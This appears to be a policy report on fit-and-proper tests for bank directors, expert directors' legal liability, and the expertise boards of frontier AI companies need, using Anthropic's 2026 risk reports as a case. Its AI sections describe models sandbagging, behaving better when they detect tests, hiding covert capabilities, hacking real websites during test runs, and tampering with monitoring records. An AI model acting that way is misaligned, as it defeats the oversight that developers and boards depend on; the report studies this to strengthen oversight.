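| Former bank supervisor | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Directors scoring 2 or more** | **4** | **1** | **4** | **0** | **3** |

All six directors have long careers and basic knowledge of every subject, so each could pass individually. As a board they fail on technology, and only one can question a trading strategy. The bank cannot rely on its executives' knowledge to fill these gaps, because the draft guidelines generally apply the criteria to executives and non-executives separately.

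Appointing Weber would improve the board's knowledge of technology, but she would be the only director who understands it well, and the others might defer to her. The bank would need to recruit a second specialist or train an existing director.

If a bank does not fix such gaps, its supervisor can require training, a different division of tasks or new members. The method is weak because banks fill in the matrix themselves. American companies exaggerate some of their directors' skills in published matrices, and a bank that wants approval has a similar motive to do so. The ECB can ask for the self-assessment and supporting documents if it doubts that a board knows enough.

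### The UK and the United States

UK regulators approve fewer directors but tie each approval to a particular job. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank needs advance approval for its top executives, its chair and the chairs of its main board committees. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, so regulators can compare a candidate's knowledge with specific duties. The bank itself assesses ordinary non-executives and notifies the regulators. Weber would therefore need approval to chair the risk committee but not to sit on it.

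US regulators do not generally have to approve bank directors. They vet the proposed directors of a new bank before it opens. After that, section 32 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act requires a bank to give advance notice of a new director mainly when it is in a troubled condition or short of capital. The regulator can then object to the person's competence, experience, character or integrity. Limiting the notice requirement saves healthy banks time and money, but an unsuitable director may have served for years by the time a bank gets into trouble. Under the rule on risk expertise, large banks' risk committees need only one qualified member.

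### Approvals, conditions and withdrawals

The ECB received 1,672 applications and other fit-and-proper notifications from large banks in 2025, two-thirds of them for supervisory (non-executive) directors. It had concerns in 41% of its assessments, most often about time commitment, experience or conflicts of interest. It imposed 27 conditions and 122 obligations and made four recommendations.

The ECB reports that 9.15% of its decisions included one of these measures, down from 14.5% in 2024. Both percentages equal the number of measures divided by the number of notifications, so a decision with two measures appears to count twice, and the true share of decisions may be lower. The ECB evidently settled most of its concerns without a formal requirement.

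Banks tend to withdraw candidates once the ECB signals that it will reject them, so the number of formal refusals is a poor measure of how strict the test is. Allen & Overy's *ECB publishes annual report on banking supervisory activities in 2021* gives earlier figures for these withdrawals.

| Year | Notifications | Withdrawals | Withdrawals as a share of notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,967 | 12 | 0.4% |
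| 2020 | 2,828 | 22 | 0.8% |
| 2021 | 2,627 | 52 | 2.0% |
| 2025 | 1,672 | 30 | 1.8% |

The 2025 share is not fully comparable with the others because Italy has since stopped assessing most reappointments, which probably removed many easy cases from the total. Removals of sitting directors are even rarer. Allen & Overy reported 17 reassessments in 2021 and no removals.

A low failure rate could mean that the test is lenient, or that banks no longer nominate people who would fail it. The published totals do not show which explanation is correct, or how many candidates withdrew because they knew too little about banking.

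There is little evidence on whether such tests changed boards. Hau, Radach and Thum, who want supervisors to track board competence, found that German boards' scores rose only slightly despite nine years of ECB assessments. But their score gives credit for work in financial markets, which the ECB does not require, and the ECB could have kept out a few dangerous candidates without raising the average.

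The revised directive gives researchers a better opportunity because they could compare banks in countries that used to assess executives only after appointment with banks in countries that already assessed them beforehand. If early assessment matters, appointments should change more in the first group. An effect on bank failures would take much longer to detect.

### Box-ticking, outsiders and delay

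When the ECB consulted on its guide, the European Association of Co-operative Banks (EACB, 2021) called the draft "very prescriptive" and said parts of it raised concerns about fundamental rights. According to the ECB's *Feedback statement* (2021), others objected that a supervisor's policies should not determine how national law is interpreted. In the final guide, the ECB says that national law still governs and promises to judge each case individually.

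The thresholds still leave some room for box-ticking. ESMA and EBA state in their draft that neither years in a post nor a degree is enough to establish adequate knowledge, yet the ECB ordinarily presumes adequate knowledge when a candidate has served long enough. A banker who approved bad mortgages for ten years would meet the threshold. The ECB can set this presumption aside if it has evidence against the candidate, such as serious regulatory findings at a former bank, but errors of judgment that broke no rule may leave no such evidence.

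The presumption also favours conventional bankers. Weber needs a training plan and a justification, while a recently retired banker may need neither. Some of the crisis studies support this preference for long experience, but it can fill a board with people who share blind spots. The ECB replies that conditional approval lets newcomers to banking join boards, and it counts varied professional backgrounds in a board's favour. Its statistics do not show whether outsiders fail more often, or how many banks never nominate one because they expect difficulty.

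The average assessment took 113 days in 2025, just within the limit of about four months. A sought-after technology executive could join another company's board in that time. The European Commission notes that these assessments make up most of the banking supervision decisions that the ECB's Governing Council adopts. The ECB says it is exploring digital tools and simpler procedures for low-risk cases.

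### What a regulator of AI companies would need

A regulator would need legal power over appointments before it could use this test for frontier AI companies. The ECB can block or remove directors, and a bank that persistently fails to comply can lose its licence. Without a comparable sanction, an AI company could ignore an unfavourable assessment.

The regulator would also need an agreed body of knowledge. The ECB's seven subjects are covered by textbooks, professional qualifications and written rules, so an interviewer can ask what happens to a bank's Tier 1 capital ratio when loans go bad and tell whether the answer is right. Some questions about AI have similarly clear answers, such as what a company's policy requires when a model reaches a capability threshold. Experts disagree on others, such as how well tests before release predict a model's later behaviour. An examiner should ask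 candidates to explain the competing views on these questions and to say what evidence would change their own minds. Marking candidates against the regulator's opinion would exclude dissenters whom a board may need.

Years of service would be an even worse measure of knowledge in this young field than in banking. A rule requiring ten years in senior posts would favour people from the few companies the regulator is supposed to check. The ECB still accepts experience from two years ago as recent, but that experience may be too old for judging a new model. The regulator would therefore need to examine candidates directly and reassess them regularly, which requires staff who understand the technology and have no stake in the companies.

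A regulator of AI companies would also need reliable records of candidates' past conduct. Bank supervisors can consult court decisions, inspection findings and other authorities' assessments. AI companies have no comparable history of supervision, so their regulator might not learn that a candidate had ignored safety warnings at a previous employer.

The collective test would be easier to adapt than the individual one because it starts from a particular company's risks and doesn't require directors to have followed a standard career path. A regulator could require at least two non-executive directors who can question managers on each major safety decision, and could interview them separately from the executives. This would show whether the board can challenge the company's experts, even if the regulator and the directors disagree about how dangerous a model is.

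## Whether expert directors face greater legal liability

Outside banking, few directors have to prove their knowledge before joining a board, but a court may examine it if the company suffers a loss and someone sues. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, judges do not hold directors to a higher standard merely because they are experts, but they can treat what an expert knew as evidence of bad faith. UK law does hold directors with expert knowledge to a higher standard.

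### Carelessness and bad faith in Delaware

Directors of a Delaware company owe it a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put its interests ahead of their own. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors made a business decision honestly and on an informed basis. A shareholder who accuses them of carelessness has to show gross negligence. The judge looks at how the directors reached the decision and does not ask whether it was a good one.

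Directors usually owe no damages even for gross negligence. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's company law lets a company exempt directors in its charter from damages for breaching the duty of care. Such provisions have become "ubiquitous", according to Vick in *Cooking Caremark?*, and since August 2022 companies have also been able to protect senior officers. The exemption does not cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of the law. Because it covers only damages, a court can still issue an injunction, as the National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)* notes.

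The outcome of a case often depends on what a director knew. Experts are more likely to notice a danger, and a director who notices one and deliberately does nothing may have acted in bad faith, while a director who misses it has at most been careless.

The same distinction governs the duty to monitor, which comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company whose employees had overbilled customers and made improper payments for referrals. *Directors Monetary Liability for Actions or Omissions Not in Good Faith* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2009) recounts that the court found directors must try in good faith to set up an adequate system for reporting such problems. Courts later clarified that directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, for example by knowingly ignoring their duty to monitor. The Caremark judge thought claims of failure to monitor were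 possibly the hardest to win in company law. The claim against Boeing's directors survived an early challenge largely because the board had no regular process for hearing about aircraft safety.

### The analyst who voted for a low price

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Emerging Communications, Inc. Shareholders Litigation* (2004) is the best-known case in which a director's expertise counted against him. Emerging Communications owned the telephone company of the US Virgin Islands. Its chairman and chief executive, Jeffrey Prosser, controlled 52% of the shares and bought the rest in 1998 for $10.25 each. After a trial, the court decided that the shares had been worth $38.05 each.

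Prosser had hidden the company's latest, more favourable forecasts from the committee of directors that negotiated the price and from its financial adviser, Houlihan. Houlihan called the price fair, and all six other directors voted for the deal.

| Director | Background | Independent of Prosser? | Liable for damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosser | Controlling shareholder | No | Yes |
| Raynor | Prosser's lawyer | No | Yes |
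| Muoio | Telecoms analyst and fund manager | No | Yes |
| Vondras | Telecoms engineer | No | No |
| Ramphal | Lawyer and diplomat | No | No |
| Goodwin | Lawyer and author | Arguably | No |
| Todman | Retired ambassador | Arguably | No |

Prosser had arranged the deal for his own benefit, and Raynor had helped him. Salvatore Muoio had only voted for it, but he had spent more than a decade analysing communications companies. He admitted that the price of $10.25 a share was at the low end of any fair value, and he had told Goodwin, who led the negotiations, that the committee might get up to $20.

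The judge concluded that Muoio knew, or had strong reason to believe, that the price was unfair. Unlike the other directors, Muoio could not plausibly say that he had relied on Houlihan, because he understood the industry at least as well as Houlihan did. The judge thought he should have urged the board to reject the price and voted against it.

Muoio also had a motive to stay quiet. One of Prosser's companies had paid him a retainer of $200,000 a year, and a few months before the vote he had sought up to $2 million more for advising on an acquisition. The judge thought Muoio had probably voted as he did either to please Prosser or in conscious disregard of his duty to the other shareholders, and the charter shield covered neither. The judge accepted that Muoio might honestly have thought the price just about fair, but in this kind of case a director who claims the shield must prove he was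 merely careless, and Muoio had not done so.

The court held Muoio jointly liable with Prosser, Raynor and two of Prosser's companies for $27.80 a share. Public shareholders had owned about 5 million shares, so the total probably exceeded $100 million, and those shareholders could in principle have demanded all of it from Muoio.

John Vondras had worked in telecommunications for more than 25 years, sat on the negotiating committee and depended on Prosser for about a tenth of his income, yet the court found no evidence that he knew the price was too low. The relevant expertise was in valuing the company's shares, which an engineer may lack even if he understands telephone networks well.

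The result also gives directors an unfortunate incentive, because one who wanted only to avoid liability might conclude that it is safer not to form an opinion. Vondras and Ramphal left nearly all the committee's work to Goodwin, who sent them confidential messages through Prosser's secretary. The charter's liability shield protected all three, while Muoio's frank remark about a $20 price became evidence against him. But Muoio could also have protected himself by voting no.

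### How far the ruling extends

Commentators disagreed about the ruling. Mondaq's *Emerging Communications Enhanced Director Liability for Experts* reported that the court held Muoio to a higher standard than the other directors. Tumas, Morton and Phillips's *The Omnipresent Specter of the Duty of Good Faith* grouped the case with three others on what good faith requires. The good-faith reading fits the judgment better, because every director had the same duty not to approve a price he knew to be unfair, and Muoio's expertise helped show that he knew the price was unfair.

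The Court of Chancery took a similar view in *In re Citigroup* (2009). Shareholders had sued the bank's directors over its losses on subprime mortgages. They argued that the directors should have noticed the danger, partly because most of them sat on the audit and risk management committee and counted as financial experts. They cited warning signs such as falling house prices, rising foreclosures and the bankruptcies of other lenders.

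The court dismissed the claim. Citigroup had a system for monitoring risk, and the committee had met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007. The warning signs were mostly public information about a worsening market, and at most they suggested that the directors had made bad business decisions. The judge also doubted that a court could tell afterwards whether directors had misjudged a risk or been unlucky.

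In a footnote, the judge wrote that expert directors do not face a higher standard of care in oversight cases "simply because of their status as an expert". The footnote also cited *Emerging Communications* for the point that what a director knows and understands is relevant to bad faith. Summaries such as Perkins Coie's *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* emphasised the first point, but the second means that another case like Muoio's could still arise.

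Shareholders would still find it hard to win such a case over a risk that the company took openly. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger observed in *In re Citigroup* (2009) that the court had recognised a duty to oversee business risk but made it extraordinarily difficult to enforce. In *Chancery Court Affirms Business Judgment Rule Protection* (2009), Wachtell Lipton welcomed the ruling as a sign that the business judgment rule would survive the financial crisis.

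### The SEC's safe harbour

The shareholders' argument in *Citigroup* relied partly on a label that federal rules had encouraged the bank to use. The SEC had foreseen this problem when it required companies to name their audit committee financial experts. The safe harbour, still in the Code of Federal Regulations, has three parts:

- Being named does not make someone an "expert" for any legal purpose, including section 11 of the Securities Act.
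- It does not give that person greater duties or liability than other members of the audit committee have.
- It does not change the duties or liability of the other directors.

Section 11 makes directors and others liable for serious errors in the documents a company files when it sells securities. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly. How much they must investigate depends on their position and the kind of information (Federal Register, 2003). Accounts certified by an auditor, for instance, count as an expert's work. Without the safe harbour, shareholders could have argued that a company's financial expert had vouched for the accounts in a similar way.

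The third part discourages the other directors from leaving the accounts to the expert. The SEC warned that committee members may consult the expert but may not give up their own responsibilities.

The SEC's safe harbour does not bind state courts on what directors owe their company. The SEC could say only that it believed the same principle "should be the case" under state law. The safe harbour also covers only the effect of being named an expert. If a retired audit partner recognises a false entry, a court could use that knowledge against her, as the Delaware court used Muoio's, whether or not the company has named her an expert. The rule also does not protect specialists in other subjects, such as cybersecurity or AI.

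### Stricter standards in the UK and Australia

Section 174 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006* (2006) builds expertise into the duty of care. A director must be as careful as a reasonably diligent person who has both:

- the knowledge, skill and experience that one may reasonably expect of someone doing that director's job, and
- the knowledge, skill and experience that the director actually has.

The first part sets a minimum for everyone, and the second can only raise it. According to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006), courts used to expect no more skill from a director than a person with the same knowledge would show, so ignorance could serve as a defence.

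Suppose a surgeon and a retired mortgage lender sit on a bank's board and both approve a fast-growing loan book because few borrowers have defaulted so far. The surgeon must show the understanding expected of any non-executive director of a bank. The lender knows that new loans take time to go bad, so a court could find the lender negligent even if it excused the surgeon. UK law also bars companies from exempting their directors from liability for negligence. Delaware allows such exemptions in a company's charter, so a lender protected by one would probably owe nothing without evidence of bad faith.

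Australian law sets a demanding minimum for directors who are not experts. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), the directors of the Centro property group had approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion. The judge called the directors intelligent, experienced and conscientious, but found that all seven, including six non-executives, had breached their duties.

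The judge in the Centro case held that every director must read and understand the accounts and compare them with what he or she knows about the company. Directors may delegate the preparation of the accounts, but they cannot leave the final check to managers or auditors. They must also pay attention to matters outside their own field, so an engineer on Centro's board could not have escaped liability by relying on a fellow director who was an accountant. Finding the errors did not require specialist knowledge, so the case gives little guidance on how much a court would demand on a harder technical subject.

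In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey (No 2)* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia refused to excuse the chairman, Brian Healey, and ordered him to pay part of the regulator's legal costs, but it did not fine or ban him.

A 2026 case involving Star Entertainment, a casino company that had dealt with a gambling promoter despite reports of criminal links, shows the limits of this approach. ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) reports that the court found against the former chief executive and the former chief legal and risk officer but cleared seven non-executive directors. Seah and Marazita explain that nothing given to the non-executives would have made a prudent director suspicious. According to Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context*, the chief legal and risk officer had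 removed information about the promoter from a draft board paper. The same commentary notes that the duty of care varies with a director's skills and experience, so an expert in money laundering might have had to ask more questions about the same papers.

The two executives received fines of A$700,000 and A$400,000 and bans of six and seven years (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026, *ASIC v Bekier*).

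### Does liability deter experts?

Muoio's case is alarming but unusual. *Outside Director Liability*, a study in the *Stanford Law Review*, concludes that US outside directors with the best insurance face little risk of paying damages themselves, except in a rare combination of circumstances. For most directors who perform poorly, a lawsuit mainly threatens their time, peace of mind and reputation.

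That conclusion concerns outside directors in general, and experts could fare worse. A safety researcher whose career depends on a reputation for good judgment may fear a lawsuit more than a retired executive does, even if insurance covers the damages. The committees experts join may also expose them to more legal risk. AACMI's *Corporate Practice Portfolio Series* describes a large fraud case in which a court dismissed claims against other directors but not similar claims against audit committee members.

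There is little evidence that liability keeps experts off boards. When Centro's directors argued that a strict rule would drive people off Australian boards, the judge predicted, without relying on data, that the pay and prestige would continue to attract capable people. In the United States, most large companies named a financial expert soon after section 407 took effect, so they evidently found enough people willing to accept the title. But they could offer those people the protection of the safe harbour, and many companies named someone already on the board.

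Companies with riskier accounts tend to add financial experts, so those experts might face more lawsuits even if their knowledge made no difference in court. Counting lawsuits therefore would not settle whether the law treats experts more harshly. A better test would compare experts and non-experts who sat on the same committee and faced the same lawsuit. To measure whether the risk of liability deters experts from joining boards, researchers would also need to know who had turned down a seat or asked for higher pay, which companies rarely disclose.

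### An alignment researcher who sees a warning sign

Suppose the board of a Delaware AI company includes an alignment researcher, who studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Managers ask the board to approve a model's release and report that the model is below a capability threshold. An appendix shows that the testers gave the model only one attempt at each task. The researcher knows that repeated attempts often reveal greater ability, but the other directors do not see the problem.

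If a director who is an alignment researcher fails to read the appendix, the liability shield in the company's charter would probably prevent any award of damages, because it covers carelessness. A UK court could ask what a reasonably diligent alignment researcher would have noticed.

If the researcher sees the problem but says nothing and votes for the release, the case resembles Muoio's. The motive could be valuable shares or a consulting contract. However, Muoio had to prove his good faith because he had approved a buyout by a controlling shareholder on unfair terms. In an ordinary oversight case, shareholders would have to present specific facts suggesting bad faith before the case could proceed. The researcher could also argue that experts disagree about how much a single attempt understates a model's ability, whereas Muoio himself had said that the price might double.

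The researcher would be safest explaining the problem, asking for more tests, voting against the release if managers refuse, and making sure the minutes record all this. The other directors would then know about the warning too, so they could no longer claim that nobody had told them. They could still approve the release after a genuine discussion, and the business judgment rule would probably protect them unless they knew the release was illegal.

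*Emerging Communications* and *Citigroup* do not settle whether the expert in this example would act in bad faith by staying silent without a financial motive. The judge's second explanation for Muoio's vote, that he consciously disregarded his duty, does not require such a motive, but Muoio had one. They also leave open whether a court would treat an underestimate of the model's abilities as a business risk, like Citigroup's mortgages, or as a safety failure, like Boeing's. A law requiring the company to follow its own threshold policy would strengthen the shareholders' case, because directors may not knowingly let a company break the law.

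Even if the shareholders won, the damages would go to them or to the company. Directors owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, so anyone else injured by the model would need a different legal claim.

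## What directors need to know to challenge an AI company on safety

The alignment researcher in the last example could object to the model's release because they knew how testers measure a model's abilities. Other safety decisions require other knowledge, so this section starts with the decisions that a frontier AI company's board may have to review.

| Decision | What managers are likely to present | What a director has to judge |
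|---|---|---|
| Has a model crossed a capability threshold? | Test scores and an argument that they fall short | Whether the tests could have missed an ability |
| Are the safeguards sufficient? | Results of alignment tests, and the share of dangerous requests that filters block | Whether the model behaves the same outside tests, and whether the filters cover every use |
| Would security protect the model from theft? | A list of controls and the results of simulated attacks | Which attackers the controls would stop, and who inside could get around them |
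| Should the company slow development? | Forecasts of progress and the cost of delay | How uncertain the forecasts are, and whether safety work can keep up |

These decisions also come up when a company uses a model internally without releasing it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was using an internal model that seemed more powerful than its best public one and had no plans to release it. A board that reviewed only product launches would not have discussed that model.

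### How a capability evaluation can miss an ability

To run a capability evaluation, testers choose tasks that represent a dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in software. They give the model instructions, tools and a time limit. Then they score its answers and compare the scores with the level that would worry them.

Tests can make a model look weaker than it is if testers allow too few attempts, provide poor tools or set a short time limit. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will usually see it fail, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A director should therefore ask how hard the testers tried to get the best performance out of the model, and whether a determined outsider could do better.

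A model might also underperform deliberately. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. A director can ask whether anyone made similar checks.

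Tests also become less useful once models solve nearly all the tasks. If one model solves 96 of 100 tasks and its successor solves 98, directors cannot tell from the scores whether the successor is slightly better or far better. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, which made it less confident in its assessment of Model 2.

Different tests can also give different impressions of the same model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* compares two results for Model 2. On AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for the public model Mythos 5. If managers had shown the board only the index, Model 2 would have looked like a small step.

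### What alignment tests can and cannot show

In alignment tests, testers look for signs that a model would act against its developer's intentions. They might give it a chance to switch off a monitoring program, for instance, and then read its reasoning and check what it did.

A model that passes every test may still fail in rare cases. If it behaves well in all of 3,000 independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in a thousand, by the usual statistical rule. A model that carries out a million tasks a week could then misbehave up to 1,000 times a week and still be consistent with the test results. Directors need to know this because a report that testing found no failures can be mistaken for a finding that the model has none.

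The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation, along with the possibility that a model's abilities or inclinations change suddenly as models get larger.

A director should also find out which assumption the rest of the company's safety argument depends on. Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk began with the claim that they were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without visible signs. Mowshowitz points out that, by Anthropic's own account, many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. He thinks the claim is probably true for now. But the evidence for it came from tests, and a model with strong covert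 capabilities might hide them during testing.

The case also claimed that monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz was sceptical because Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 test runs, including three in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Directors can ask how long the last failure went unnoticed even if they don't understand neural networks.

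An outside review can help, but directors should know how much the reviewers saw. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

### Safeguards and security

A filter's effectiveness depends on how often it catches a dangerous request and how much of the company's traffic it covers. If it stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks but checks only 90% of traffic, it stops about 89% overall. It will stop fewer if people who want to misuse the model find a route it doesn't cover.

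The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports such a gap at Anthropic, where the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Measuring the filters' accuracy would not have revealed this. A director could have asked for a list of every way to reach the model and the safeguards that applied to each.

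Filters also protect the public only while the company controls the model. A model is a large file of numbers called weights, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's filters. The board needs someone who can ask which attackers the company expects to stop, from ordinary criminals to foreign intelligence services. That person should also ask how many people and programs can reach the weights, how quickly anyone would notice a large transfer, and whether outsiders have tried to break in.

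AI companies also have to treat their own models as possible insider threats. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a plan in Anthropic's policy to record critical AI development work and search the records for threats from both staff and AI systems. A security director from a bank would know how to monitor employees with access to money, but would need help judging whether an AI agent could tamper with the records meant to expose it.

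### Safety management in hazardous industries

Chemical plants, airlines and nuclear power stations have long had to control accidents that happen too rarely for counting them to teach much. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later found that BP had taken its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. A drop in slips and falls is little evidence that a refinery won't explode, just as a drop in a chatbot's offensive answers is little evidence that it couldn't help someone make a weapon.

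An experienced safety manager looks for near misses, such as the unintended internet access, and asks whether the company fixed the underlying cause or only the one incident. They also ask who has the authority to stop work and whether anyone has used it recently. They would look for weaknesses like Boeing's deficient procedure for removing parts.

They would also notice whether managers must show that a model is safe enough before they proceed, or objectors must show that it is dangerous. Missing evidence delays the release only in the first case.

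These methods are limited because AI developers do not have a complete list of what a new model can do, whereas a refinery's engineers know which chemicals can explode and at what temperature. In its August report, Anthropic considered eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz called the list useful but objected that addressing eight known dangers gives little assurance about others.

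### Forecasts, and evidence that would change a manager's mind

A decision to slow down depends on forecasts, because it is meant to gain time before a danger arrives. Directors should ask for a range as well as a best estimate, and for a record of how earlier forecasts turned out. They should also know what the company has promised. According to Zinner, Anthropic separates its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry in its policy, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

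Directors should ask managers what evidence would change their minds. Before a round of tests, for example, the board can have managers write down the score at which they would conclude that a model had crossed the threshold. If the model reaches that score, managers may still argue that the test was flawed, but they will have to explain why they accepted it beforehand. If they cannot name any result that would change their conclusion, the tests are not informing the decision.

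Such a record also makes it harder to change a threshold quietly. Anthropic reworded its thresholds for AI research and for biological weapons before the August report. Mowshowitz found the new research threshold acceptable, though harder to understand, but expected that AI companies would generally change a threshold when a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. He accepted that rules sometimes need loosening but wanted a higher bar for doing so, especially when a model was about to cross a threshold. By analogy with banking, directors should treat a change proposed at that point like a request to raise a risk limit that a trading desk is about to breach. The request may be reasonable, but directors should be suspicious of its timing.

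### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's treatment in 2026 of a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows how these skills might be useful. Zinner explains that the company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for its models to improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. Anthropic only has to expect this doubling, but it must also be plausible that AI's contribution to research explains a substantial part of it, and further acceleration must seem likely.

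The public record developed quickly:

- **14 August:** Anthropic published a risk report covering the period to 15 July. It said AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of 2.
- **26 October:** In the document it filed to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- **2 November:** It amended the filing to add that this had already happened in the past, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.
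- **5 November:** METR published a review of the August report and a separate assessment of the acceleration.
- **9 November:** Anthropic said it did not consider its new model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, but was uncertain.
- **10 November:** It amended the filing again to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

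The last two statements can both be true because one is about a single model and the other about the company's research as a whole.

Anthropic's private version of the August report was less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it "seems plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

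METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's main criticism was therefore that the public wording hid how close the judgement was.

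A director who knew some statistics would have looked at the margin of error before the estimate. METR later estimated from AECI scores that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic's own estimate of 1.97 was about as uncertain, there was a nearly even chance that the true figure was above 2, though Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance. A board told only that the figure was less than 2 might have assumed there was a comfortable margin.

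The result also depends on the baseline. METR used March 2024 to October 2025, and Brinsa notes that if Anthropic progressed slowly in that period, the later increase could look larger. The policy also compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had made without much help from AI. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in the baseline period and now rises by 19, a ratio of 1.9. If Anthropic's fastest earlier pace was 12 points a year, the ratio under the second comparison is about 1.6.

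The estimate also depends on which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

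METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, it would have risen to only 1.2 without AI. That would satisfy the policy's condition about AI's contribution, but METR called its guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the figure.

### Why a twelvefold speed-up can mean a doubling

Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how this figure and METR's estimate could both be roughly right, though a director might think that they conflict or that the staff must be exaggerating. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

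Models improve because researchers find better methods and because companies use more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, two in total. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, it still contributes one unit, so better methods must contribute three times as much as before to double the total to four. Cotra gives a range of about two to three times.

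Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which means that

rate of new methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, tripling the rate takes 3² = 9 times as much labour, and doubling it takes 4 times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra ultimately guesses that researchers would need to work about ten times as fast to double overall progress. The assumptions are debatable, and a poll in which staff voted with emoji is weak evidence. In a discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, one commenter similarly argued that if half of a job is not coding, and the coding is useless without the rest, then even instant coding can at most double the output.

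METR (2026) had already warned about this kind of evidence in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. It also urged Anthropic to publish earlier signs of acceleration. A director who had read the review would have had a list of things to check in August.

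### Questions a director could have asked

Suppose a director received the private version of the August report before Anthropic published the other one.

| Question | Expertise behind it |
|---|---|
| How close is the estimate to 2, compared with its margin of error? | Statistics |
| Which earlier period did you compare with, and would another change the answer? | Statistics, knowledge of the company's past models |
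| Does the estimate include unreleased models, and can the tests still tell them apart? | Capability evaluation |
| How much faster would research be without AI, given new staff and computing power? | Experience of running AI research |
| Why is the public wording more confident than the private wording? | Audit or disclosure experience |
| What result next quarter would make you say that we have met the threshold? | Forecasting |
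| What must we do once we meet it, and could we start tomorrow? | Safety management |
| Who disagrees with this conclusion, and can we speak to them? | General board experience |

The question about readiness became more important in November, when Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold and was still "evaluating the implications". The measures planned under the policy for that situation include closer monitoring of AI development, ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments. A board that had asked in August could have known by November which of these measures were ready.

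The November announcement would have called for more questions about forecasts. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. A company has good reason to act on forecasts, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research has happened, but forecasts are harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who could see it.

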